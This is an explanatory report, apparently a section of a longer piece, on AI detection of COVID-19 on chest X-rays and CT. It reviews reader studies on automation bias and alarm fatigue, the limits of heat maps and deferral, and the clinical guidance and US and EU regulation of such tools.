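In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities*, Giuliani, Masci and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists with less than a year of experience read 500 X-rays without AI, then again three months later with it.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader, alone | 80.6% | 93.2% |
| First reader, with AI | 99.7% | 87.8% |
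| Second reader, alone | 82.9% | 95.5% |
| Second reader, with AI | 99.0% | 89.5% |
| AI alone | 96.9% | 63.9% |

The junior readers filtered the AI's output, since the tool alone reported 36% of absent findings as present and the assisted readers only 10% to 12%. But they made more false detections than they had without the tool, and Giuliani and colleagues found that the readers had accepted some of the AI's mistakes uncritically, a sign of automation bias. The near-perfect sensitivity is probably overstated because the reference standard was set by a senior radiologist who used the same software. Any error that the software led all three readers to make would count as a correct finding.

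### The missing trials

None of these reading experiments shows whether patients fare better. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a breast-screening trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, without more false alarms or more cancers between screenings.

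No comparable randomised trial of a COVID-19 detection tool seems to exist. In the nearest one, *Conventional Versus Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Interpretation of Chest Radiographs*, Hwang, Goo and colleagues (2023) randomised 3,576 patients with acute respiratory symptoms at a Seoul emergency department. Trainee radiologists read the X-rays with or without a general chest AI tool, and the researchers established the true diagnoses from medical records at least 30 days later. Sensitivity for acute chest disease was 67.2% with AI and 66.0% without, and the false-positive rates were 19.3% and 18.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. A tool from the same product line sharply raised the junior readers' sensitivity in Rome, and this contrast is a reason for caution about results from selected images and unhurried readers.

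*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies. Eighteen were retrospective or cross-sectional, the only randomised trial concerned mammography, and none assessed patient outcomes. AI assistance tended to help less experienced image readers most.

### What review costs in time

Assuming two minutes per X-ray, reading the 2,129 flagged images takes about 71 hours, and reading all 10,000 takes about 333. Reviewing only the flagged images therefore saves about 262 hours if the alternative is to read every image. If these people would not otherwise have been X-rayed, all 71 hours are extra work, and nine in ten of the flagged images will be false alarms.

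AI can add to radiologists' work even where they already read every image. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage tools can slow down radiologists, who have to work out which detections are true. However, EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* covers a recent experiment by Lemke and colleagues in which AI shortened reading times but did not make readings more accurate.

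Disagreements between the AI and the reader also take time. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review, includes a study in which AI replaced one of two radiologists. That halved the initial readings, but cases needing a further decision rose by 305% at one threshold and by 113% at a stricter one. A COVID-19 tool with many false detections would create a similar backlog if every disagreement went to a second doctor.

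Using AI to order the queue avoids some of this, since radiologists read each image once. *Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Model* describes software at a national COVID-19 screening facility that detected pneumonia and moved abnormal X-rays forward for faster reporting. But a faster report helps only if somebody can act on it. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) turned AI prioritisation on or off on randomly chosen days in five English hospital groups. Over 93,326 X-rays, the median time to a report fell from 47 to 34 hours, but the time to a CT scan stayed at 53 days and the time to a cancer diagnosis hardly changed. Nick Woznitza told UCLH BRC that the delays came after the report, in telling patients and arranging scans and appointments.

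The AI and the radiologists in that trial disagreed on 30% of the X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements and found something to act on in 4,994, or 19%. The paper's headline figure of 23.9% seems to include another 1,756 that nobody reviewed. In 53 patients who turned out to have lung cancer, the AI had flagged an X-ray that the radiologist reported as normal. These patients waited a median of 106 days for the diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both the AI and the radiologist had found something abnormal.

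The viral test is usually the slow step in diagnosing COVID-19. *Role of Imaging in the Management of Patients with SARS-CoV-2 Lung Involvement* mentions a CT tool that flagged positive scans in a median of about half a minute, while drafting a report took 16 minutes. RT-PCR takes three hours or more in the laboratory, but at night a radiologist may not be free for hours either. If swabs are plentiful, a hospital can take one as soon as the tool flags a patient and have the radiologist read the image while the sample is processed. The reading then doesn't reduce the number of tests, but it may reveal heart failure or bacterial pneumonia in time to start treatment before the test result comes back.

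## How wrong AI output misleads the people who review it

Reviewers who see a wrong AI result sometimes make mistakes they would not have made alone. This is called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. With a COVID-19 tool, automation bias makes the radiologist's errors depend partly on the tool's, so human review removes fewer false detections than expected from their separate error rates.

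### From a wrong result to a wrong diagnosis

Suppose a tool reports "COVID-19 suspected" on the X-ray of a patient with heart failure. The radiologist sees this before forming an opinion, so COVID-19 is the first diagnosis they consider. *Do as AI say*, a study of physicians who received diagnostic advice, suggests that people then look for features that fit the advice. The hazy areas in the lungs fit well enough, so the radiologist approves the result without checking the size of the heart or last month's X-ray. A false negative can also end the search early, because the radiologist no longer expects to find anything.

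AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham used eye-tracking cameras to look for this shorter search. Ten readers examined mammograms with and without a commercial AI tool. When the tool missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Their eyes also fixed on slightly fewer points per second (0.44 instead of 0.47) and for slightly less time (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56). These changes are small compared with the fall in sensitivity, so a less thorough search is probably only part of the explanation. Some readers may have noticed the cancer and then deferred to the tool.

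AI can also make radiologists search for longer. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists looked for lung nodules on 180 X-rays. When the AI's box correctly marked a nodule, they took about five seconds longer than without the box and looked at more of the lungs. The researchers did not analyse eye movements for wrong boxes, but the diagnoses show that one radiologist relied on the tool far more than the others.

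That reader agreed with about 95% of the AI output, although the researchers had told all three readers that its sensitivity and specificity were only 80%. Of 12 nodules on X-rays where the AI drew no box, the reader found eight without AI and two with it. On 12 normal X-rays where the AI wrongly drew a box, the reader was correct on seven without AI and two with it. The other two readers found slightly more of the unmarked nodules with AI and made only three errors between them on the wrongly marked X-rays. Over all 180 images, the first reader's specificity still rose from 63% to 82%, because the tool was more accurate than the reader. Copying a more accurate tool can improve a reader's average results, but the reader is then no longer checking the tool's output independently.

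### Planted errors on chest X-rays

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested how wrong AI results affect radiologists reading chest X-rays. Their pilot study concerned lung cancer, not COVID-19. Six radiologists read the same 90 X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer, in each of four sessions at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

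In the first session, the radiologists had no AI result. In the others, each X-ray was labelled "normal" or "abnormal", and the radiologists believed the labels came from an AI program. The researchers had chosen the labels themselves and made 12 of them wrong, with eight false positives and four missed cancers. They also varied whether the radiologists believed the AI result would stay in the patient's file, and whether a box outlined the suspicious area. One radiologist recognised the deception, so the analysis covers the other five. The table shows their errors on the 12 wrongly labelled X-rays.

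| Session | Cancers missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept on file, with a box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Without AI, the radiologists missed almost none of the four cancers, but they missed between a fifth and a third of them when the AI labeled them "normal". The exact rates are uncertain because five readers and four cancers give only 20 readings per session. The eight healthy X-rays were also unusually hard to read; even without AI, the radiologists called about half of them suspicious. When the labels were correct, the radiologists did better with AI than without it.

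A larger experiment with mammograms suggests that experience only partly protects radiologists from wrong suggestions. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists ten correct suggestions to establish trust, then 40 more, 12 of them wrong. The share of correct ratings fell from 80% with correct suggestions to 20% with wrong ones among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers supplied the suggestions themselves instead of using a working tool, and wrong ones were unusually frequent.

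Counting how often doctors agree with wrong AI results overstates how much the AI misleads them, because some cases are hard for both. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) covers 5,264 AI-assisted readings by pathologists, including 120 in which the AI was wrong. The final diagnosis matched the AI's error in 93 of those 120. But in 81 of the 93, the pathologist's diagnosis without AI had also been wrong, so the diagnosis changed from right to wrong in only 12.

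In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors gave the AI's wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations when they could see it and in 19 of 47 when it was hidden from them. The difference could be due to chance.

### Evidence from COVID-19 imaging

No published experiment seems to have tested how deliberately wrong AI results affect radiologists' COVID-19 diagnoses. In *Evidence of a cognitive bias in the quantification of COVID-19 with CT*, a randomised trial, AI support reduced radiologists' average overestimate of the affected share of the lungs from 9.5% to 1.0%. The AI estimates influenced the radiologists for the better, but the trial did not test the effect of wrong estimates.

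The closest study of wrong results is *To Trust or Not to Trust* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and colleagues, 2024). Two radiologists at a Spanish hospital reviewed results from a COVID-19 X-ray tool, each shown with a heat map, and said whether they agreed. In the researchers' test, only 46 of the tool's 173 positive results were correct. The two radiologists rejected 57 of 64 and 63 of 64 correct outputs, respectively, but accepted 14 of 16 and 13 of 14 wrong ones.

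Miró-Nicolau and colleagues interpret this as distrust, which fits the first pair of figures but not the second. The pattern is nearly the reverse of good judgement, so the published table may have its "trusted" and "not trusted" rows swapped. The radiologists also had to judge the result and the heat map together, so they may have rejected some correct results because the map was poor. Given these doubts and the fact that there were only two readers, the study cannot establish how often COVID-19 tools mislead radiologists.

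The effect could well be stronger for COVID-19 than for lung cancer, because an X-ray often contains less evidence to weigh against the AI result. In the study by Baruah and colleagues, radiologists were right only about 60% of the time without AI. Radiologists who are that unsure of an image have little reason to overrule a confident AI score.

### When false alarms make people dismiss correct ones

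Frequent false alarms can have the opposite effect, known as alarm fatigue, in which people start to dismiss alarms, including correct ones. In the earlier example of 10,000 people screened with the Monza tool at 2% prevalence, 1,940 of the 2,129 positive results are false. A reviewer who rejected all the positive results without looking would be right 91% of the time but would find no infected patients. A reviewer who dismissed just one in five of the correct positives would miss 38 infected people, in addition to the 11 the tool missed.

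A radiologist who gets used to dismissing AI flags during a summer with few infections, when nearly every flag is false, may also keep dismissing them after infections rise and many more flags are correct.

There is little direct evidence of alarm fatigue in image reading, because the experiments described here did not follow readers through months of false alarms. Chen's mammography study found a possible sign of it. On 14 healthy cases with false AI prompts, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% with the tool, so they dismissed more false alarms. In Bernstein's study, false labels had the opposite effect. The results may differ because the mammography tool showed a score for each marked area, sometimes as low as 10%, while Bernstein's radiologists saw only "normal" or "abnormal". Low scores may have reassured the readers that a doubtful area was harmless.

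Doctors who distrust AI from the outset can still accept some of its errors. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, calls this distrust algorithmic aversion and lists it alongside automation bias. In *User Trust on an Explainable AI-based Medical Diagnosis Support System* (2022), radiologists agreed with a model only 46.4% of the time, although it performed well on its dataset. Yet for three chest findings, including an enlarged heart, they were more inclined to trust its explanations when its predictions were wrong than when they were correct.

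### What a heat map can reveal

Developers often offer explanations as the remedy, usually a saliency map (a heat map showing which parts of the image most influenced the score). In Grad-CAM, a common method, the network's last layers summarise the X-ray as a coarse grid, for instance 10 by 10 squares. Grad-CAM calculates how much each square contributed to the score and stretches the grid over the original image.

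Heat maps helped researchers discover that networks were relying on letters and image borders, but they are less helpful for judging a single result. If a network mistakes heart failure for COVID-19, the map will probably highlight the hazy lungs, just as it would for a correct detection. *Checklist for responsible deep learning modeling of medical images* (2020) found that most studies of COVID-19 tools presented heat maps without assessing whether they were valid, even though some maps highlighted areas outside the lungs.

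*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested whether the maps reveal individual errors. The researchers trained two kinds of network on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. The networks looked for 12 findings, such as pneumonia and fluid around the lungs, but not for COVID-19. Each network made 303,768 decisions.

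For each decision, the researchers measured how strongly the map was concentrated on the chest:

E = share of the map's weight inside the chest ÷ share of the image that the chest occupies

If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the map's weight, E is 1.5. A map spread evenly over the image has an E of 1. If heat maps exposed errors, false detections would tend to have a lower E than correct ones. The table gives the results for the convolutional network, with AUCs for telling correct detections from false ones in the last two columns. Confidence is the score's distance from the threshold.

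| Hospital | Positive results that were false | AUC using the heat map (E) | AUC using confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 64% | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Stanford | 47% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Hanoi | 57% | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The heat map was useless at two sites and less informative than the network's confidence at the third. Chapagai and colleagues also built an error detector from confidence measures, tuned it at the NIH and then added E. This raised the detector's AUC by at most 0.011 and lowered it by 0.023 in Hanoi. Maps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at the NIH but fewer in Hanoi, so the detector applied the wrong rule there.

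The way the maps are calculated explains part of the failure. In this kind of network, the values of the full map add up to the score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor, so the map presents the evidence behind the score in another form without adding any. The study tested only one property of the maps and involved no doctors, so it does not rule out that a radiologist could find them useful.

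Experiments with doctors have had mixed results. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that heat maps helped radiologists who were looking for lung lesions on 50 X-rays. Lesions are often small and easy to overlook, so directing attention to the right spot can help. COVID-19 usually appears as a more spread-out haze, and the difficulty is knowing what caused it.

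In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) showed 33 physicians and medical students correct and wrong AI diagnoses with eight kinds of explanation. Half the participants trusted the wrong diagnoses, and heat maps led to the most false diagnoses. The explanation participants liked most, a box combined with a written report, still led to 32% false diagnoses and 20% partly false ones. But participants saw only one correct and one wrong example of each kind, so the differences between explanations may come from the images.

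Explanations may work better if they give the reader something to check. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 56 doctors and medical students judged whether X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. Half could open a card that named a region to inspect and the signs to look for there. When the AI was wrong, people with access to the cards looked back and forth between the AI result and the X-ray 8.5 times on average, compared with 6.0 times for the others. They rejected 56.5% of the wrong results, compared with 51.2% for the others, but the researchers did not test whether that small difference was more than chance.

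### Passing uncertain cases to a person

With deferral, also called selective prediction, the tool withholds uncertain results and leaves the decision to a person. A COVID-19 tool might report scores below 0.2 as negative and scores above 0.8 as positive, and defer the rest. Deferral is meant to keep reviewers from seeing the least reliable results.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 US clinicians. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including X-rays and laboratory results, and chose treatments for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive lung disease. They had no AI for the first three patients. For the other six, one group saw every AI prediction, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to mislead.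 The table covers the conditions for which the AI prediction was wrong or withheld.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Unnecessary treatments (false positives) | Missed treatments (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong AI result shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| AI result withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Deferral removed the extra unnecessary treatments, but missed treatments remained as common as before. Clinicians may have taken the tool's lack of output as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this. Accuracy recovered fully among clinicians who had used clinical decision tools before, but they were also more likely to be physicians and differed from the others in age and sex.

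The experiment overstated the benefit of deferral because the researchers used the true diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction. A real tool can only use its own score to decide which cases to defer. If a network has learned to associate a style of letter with COVID-19, the markers on a new hospital's images can push an uninfected patient's score to 0.98. The tool won't defer that case, because the score doesn't show that the image is unfamiliar. In the Hanoi data, Chapagai and colleagues kept only the more confident half of the convolutional network's positive results. The share of false positives fell from 57% to 42%, so a reviewer would still have seen about 240 confident errors among 580 results. Deferral is useful when few of the tool's confident results at a hospital are wrong, which the hospital can find out only by testing.

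### Measures that may help, and what they cost

Asking reviewers to record an opinion before they see the AI result may reduce overreliance on it. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of face matching, cites preliminary evidence for this. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, junior doctors diagnosed children's fractures before seeing the AI result. After seeing it, they corrected 4.1% of their diagnoses and changed 1.5% from right to wrong. The gains can therefore outweigh the losses, but the study can't show how much bias the first opinion prevented because no group saw the AI result from the start.

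Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the AI's output can still be misled by it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found that wrong AI advice overturned correct first assessments at a rate of 7%. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists also answered first without AI. Wrong advice then lowered their accuracy by 7%, while correct advice raised it by 3%.

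The main drawback of this measure is the time it takes. Thirty extra seconds per image would add about 18 hours to the review of 2,129 flagged X-rays. The measure also conflicts with using AI to select or order the images, because a radiologist who receives only flagged X-rays already knows the AI result.

A hospital can tell reviewers how often the tool is wrong on the hospital's own patients. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations among the possible remedies for automation bias, but one of Matsumoto's three readers followed almost every result despite knowing the error rates. The most useful figure is probably the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, but someone has to measure it locally and update it as infections rise and fall. A reviewer who learns that nine in ten flags are false may start dismissing them all.

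Auditing the cases where reviewers rejected the AI result can show whether they were right to do so. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a majority of the radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 instances and was right in 76 of them. For COVID-19, a hospital would need viral test results to determine who was right.

An audit requires a record of the AI result, but keeping one may encourage radiologists to agree with the AI. Bernstein's radiologists made more false positives when they believed the result would stay on file than when they believed it would be deleted (86.0% versus 80.5%). The researchers suggest that agreeing with a recorded AI result may seem safer if a case leads to a legal claim. Gommers, a mammography researcher, told the Radiological Society of North America that radiologists need to feel accountable for their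 own decisions. Hospitals could try to encourage this accountability by keeping audits separate from disciplinary procedures, though none of these studies tested that approach.

An audit of overrides misses automation bias, because a reviewer who accepts a wrong AI result has not overridden anything. To find these errors, the hospital has to give viral tests to a random sample of patients on whom the AI and the reviewer agreed, including some whom both considered uninfected. If it also records what reviewers thought before they saw the AI's result, it can count how many of the shared errors involved a reviewer who was right at first.

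## What clinical guidance and regulation ask for

A hospital that wants to use AI to look for COVID-19 on chest images has to follow three kinds of rule. Clinical guidance covers when doctors should order a scan for this purpose. The tool's authorisation covers what its manufacturer may sell it to do. Oversight rules cover who must be able to monitor the tool and overrule it. Even with an authorised tool and a radiologist who checks its results carefully, a hospital could still go against clinical guidance by scanning patients who only needed a swab test.

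### When to use chest imaging

When viral tests were scarce, the American College of Radiology, the professional body for US radiologists, recommended that doctors not use CT to screen for COVID-19 or as a first-line test to diagnose it (ACR, 2020). It advised them to reserve CT for hospitalised patients with symptoms and a specific reason for a scan. Even when an X-ray or CT scan suggested COVID-19, a viral test had to confirm it.

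One reason was that COVID-19 looks like influenza and other infections on a scan, and influenza was then much more common in the United States. Another was that a scanner room might have to stay empty for about an hour after an infected patient was scanned. Some practices were already using CT to decide whom to swab. The ACR urged caution because a normal scan does not exclude infection, and no one should leave quarantine because of one.

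The advice dates from 22 March 2020, and in June 2026 the college's page showed no later revision or withdrawal. Some of its reasoning is out of date because viral tests are no longer scarce, but their availability weakens the case for diagnosing COVID-19 by CT. The CT findings also still overlap with those of other infections.

The second edition of the World Health Organization's guidelines on chest imaging (WHO, 2022), which replaces the June 2020 edition, gives different advice for three situations.

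| Patient | Suggestion | Certainty of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Contact of a case, no symptoms | Do not use imaging to diagnose COVID-19 | Low |
| Symptoms, and a viral test with timely results | Do not use imaging to diagnose COVID-19 | Moderate |
| Symptoms, but no viral test, a delayed result, or a negative result despite strong suspicion | Use imaging along with clinical and laboratory data | Moderate |

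All three recommendations are conditional, which means the benefits probably outweigh the harms only in some circumstances. Health authorities are supposed to discuss them with the people affected before turning them into policy.

The advice for people without symptoms relies on indirect evidence from patients admitted to a hospital for other reasons, 5.3% of whom were infected. CT had a sensitivity of 18% and a specificity of 98%. Among 1,000 such patients, it would detect about 10 of the 53 infected ones and wrongly flag about 19 others. The negative predictive value was 96%, only slightly above the 94.7% chance that a patient was uninfected before the scan.

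WHO pooled studies of CT and X-rays in people with symptoms. Across 22 studies, CT had a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 81%. Across six studies, X-rays had a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 71%. The likelihood ratios from those studies can be used to calculate the chance that a patient is infected after a positive or negative result.

| Chance before the scan | After positive CT | After negative CT | After positive X-ray | After negative X-ray |
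|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 54% | 3% | 38% | 9% |
| 50% | 83% | 12% | 71% | 29% |
| 80% | 95% | 36% | 91% | 62% |

If a doctor puts the chance of infection at 50% before imaging, it is still more than 25% after a negative X-ray. No result in the table is conclusive for a patient in the middle row, so doctors should still consider a viral test after imaging. Likewise, under the guideline's case definitions, typical findings on a scan make a suspected case "probable", but only a viral test can make it "confirmed".

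The second edition also broadened what counts as a timely test. The 2020 wording, given in Radiology Business' *World Health Organization urges against using chest imaging to diagnose COVID-19*, referred to RT-PCR, while the 2022 wording refers to virological testing, which includes rapid antigen tests. A clinic that waits two days for RT-PCR but has antigen tests on hand therefore has less reason to use imaging than under the first edition.

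WHO's more recent *Clinical management of COVID-19* (2025) is consistent with this. It treats RT-PCR and similar tests as the reference method and accepts antigen tests where those are unavailable or too slow to be useful. If a patient with pneumonia has one negative swab from the nose or throat, doctors should take further samples, including some from the lower airways. Chest imaging may help them diagnose the pneumonia and find complications, which is a different task from identifying the virus.

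These rules limit the use of imaging, whether a person or AI software reads the images. The WHO advises against using an X-ray to diagnose COVID-19 if a patient with symptoms can have a viral test the same day.

The pooled figures come from studies without AI, so a much more accurate AI reader could in principle justify different advice. WHO's reviewers excluded AI studies because many used image databanks with little clinical information, compared groups in ways prone to bias, and lacked independent validation. WHO made AI a research priority, asking how much it helps radiologists with different levels of experience. Guy Frija, who chaired the guideline group, also named AI as an open question in RSNA's *WHO Issues Global Guidance for Chest Imaging in COVID-19*.

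Under the guidance, AI could still be used on images that doctors have ordered for other reasons. Both organisations want radiologists to recognise signs of COVID-19 on such images, and software running in the background could help. But when the virus is uncommon, many of the cases it flagged would be false positives.

### What US regulators allowed during the pandemic

The FDA normally reviews diagnostic imaging software before a company can sell it. In 2020 it issued an enforcement policy telling manufacturers which rules it did not intend to enforce for the time being. Axis Imaging News' *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Enforcement Policy for Imaging Systems During COVID-19* reports that the policy covered X-ray, ultrasound and magnetic resonance systems, as well as image analysis software. The FDA wanted to make more equipment available while reducing staff and patient exposure to the virus.

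The enforcement policy differs from an emergency use authorisation, such as the one for the Tiger Tech armband, in which the FDA examines evidence about a particular product. A manufacturer that relied on the policy could not claim that the FDA had found its software accurate for COVID-19.

The policy was to last only as long as the public health emergency, which the government planned to end on 11 May 2023, according to AHA's *FDA releases transition plans for medical device enforcement* (2023). Goodwin's *The Long Unwinding Road* (2023) lists the imaging policy among the 15 covered by the final transition plan. Emergo by UL's *US FDA readies transition plans* describes a 180-day transition in three phases, starting at least 45 days after the FDA finalised the plan. The FDA issued its *Transition Plan for Medical Devices That Fall Within Enforcement Policies* (2023) on 27 March, 45 days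 before the emergency was due to end. A 180-day transition starting on 11 May would end on 7 November 2023.

A company that wants to sell COVID-19 imaging software in the United States must now meet the ordinary requirements. Hospitals that acquired a tool in 2020 or 2021 should find out whether the manufacturer later obtained clearance, and for what use.

### What an intended use permits

Regulators evaluate medical software for its intended use, which specifies what the tool detects, in which patients, from which images, and what the user should do with the result. For example, FDA clearance to flag signs of pneumonia does not cover identifying COVID-19 as the cause.

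The wording also determines how much a hospital can leave to the software. US regulations define a class of radiology triage software that analyses images and notifies a clinician when one may be urgent. The software does not remove any image from the reading queue, and the usual reading remains the default for every patient. It can therefore move a suspicious X-ray forward, but its clearance does not support using it to rule out disease, which a hospital would be doing if it let radiologists skip every X-ray the software marks as normal.

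US doctors can often use a device for something other than its intended purpose if they think this is right for a patient, but the regulator has not assessed the device for that other purpose. A test of how well software prioritizes cases in a queue cannot show that its negative results are safe to act on.

### What the EU requires of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a duty of human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The safeguards should match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

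- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

The provider of a COVID-19 X-ray tool could help by stating its error rates for patients with other kinds of pneumonia and giving staff an easy way to record that they disagree. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

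Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to overrule a diagnostic tool, but it does not clearly require a qualified person to review every result before anyone acts on it. For AI that identifies people remotely by their faces or other features, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for diagnostic tools.

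The duty to keep reviewers aware of automation bias is sensible but may achieve little by itself. Matsumoto and colleagues found that radiologists can rely too heavily on a tool even when they know its error rates. A hospital could document that it had trained its staff, given them an override button and appointed a supervisor, while its radiologists still accepted most of the tool's mistakes.

### When the EU duty begins for medical devices

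The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment of July 2026, sets two starting dates:

| How the AI Act classes the system | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|
| By its use, as listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| As a regulated product, or a safety component of one, under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

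Medical devices come under Annex I if an outside body must assess them, as is generally the case for diagnostic software. The date for a typical COVID-19 imaging tool is therefore 2 August 2028. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, this date was postponed by one year because standards, guidance and the bodies needed to assess products were not ready.

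Some tools may also fall under the earlier date. IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* (2026) notes that Annex III may include some medical devices, and one of the annex's entries covers systems for triaging patients in emergency healthcare. A tool like CURIAL-Rapide, which sorts patients on arrival, could fit that description. For medical devices that Annex III also covers, the amendment's introductory text directs providers to the approval procedure for medical devices but does not specify which date applies. A cautious developer of a triage tool would prepare for December 2027.

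In March 2026, as IPN reports, the European Parliament proposed moving medical devices and the other products in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, where only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. The final amendment moved machinery but left medical devices in Section A, so their manufacturers will have to follow both the AI Act and the EU's medical device law.

The European Commission could still narrow the oversight duty. By 2 August 2027 it must specify where device law already gives equal or better protection. There, it may limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, including Article 14, provided the overall level of protection does not fall. This power does not cover Article 26, so hospitals would still have to appoint competent overseers even if the Commission limited the manufacturer's duties.

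A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the starting date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. However, providers and hospitals must make systems intended for public authorities comply by 2 August 2030, and these systems may include tools bought by some public hospitals.

This exemption could discourage improvements. If a manufacturer discovered that its 2021 model relied on the lettering on X-rays, rebuilding the model could count as a significant change and bring it under the AI Act's full set of duties. Medical device law still requires the manufacturer to deal with safety problems, but the AI Act adds no further incentive.

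Providers and hospitals must already take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who use their systems, taking into account the staff's training and the patients concerned. The July amendment clarified that they do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### What WHO asks of AI in health

WHO has also published non-binding guidance on AI in health generally. Its 2021 report on ethics and governance sets out six principles. The first is to protect human autonomy, which means that people should remain in control of health systems and medical decisions. The others concern safety and the public interest, transparency, accountability, equity, and whether a system stays useful and sustainable.

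The report recommends supervision at several points in a tool's life, with patients and clinicians helping to evaluate it before and after it enters use. This is broader than having a doctor approve each result, and could include weekly monitoring and repeated local tests.

In 2023 WHO advised regulators to consider whether developers have clearly stated a system's intended use and tested it on independent data that represent the people and places where it will be used. Most early COVID-19 imaging models would have failed on the second point, and human approval of each result would not have made up for the lack of such testing.

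### The case for less supervision

Supporters of less supervision can point to hospitals with no radiologist on duty at night, or none at all. If the only alternative is an emergency doctor with little training in reading chest images, requiring a specialist's approval may mean that nobody gets a result in time. WHO suggests sending the images to a radiologist elsewhere. This spreads radiologists' time more evenly but requires a reliable connection and an available radiologist.

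The case for using imaging to diagnose COVID-19 is stronger when viral test results are delayed, and WHO accepts imaging in that situation. Since 2020, however, rapid antigen tests have made these delays easier to avoid.

The case for using AI alone therefore seems strongest in clinics that have an X-ray machine but no radiologists or viral tests. But these clinics are also the hardest places to check a tool. Without viral tests, they cannot count its false detections and missed cases, and their patients and equipment may differ greatly from those in the training data. A health authority could send enough tests for a trial period, but until then the clinic would not know whether the tool worked there.

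Radiologists did no better than the tool in some COVID-19 studies, so reviewers may also add little accuracy. That would be a reason to replace the reviewer with a better check, such as a viral test, rather than to let the tool work unchecked. Patients would still need a doctor to look for illnesses that a swab cannot detect.

Regulators have already allowed some medical AI to work without a specialist. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Depending on the result, a family doctor either refers the patient to an eye specialist or repeats the test in a year. In 2022 a chest X-ray tool called ChestLink received European certification to report X-rays on its own when it finds no abnormalities.

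Neither is a close precedent for COVID-19. Damage to the retina is visible in the photograph, but many people infected with the coronavirus have clear lungs, so ChestLink could correctly find nothing abnormal on an infectious patient's X-ray. The retinal disease also usually develops over years, so a missed case may still be found at the next test, while an infectious patient can start an outbreak on a ward within days.

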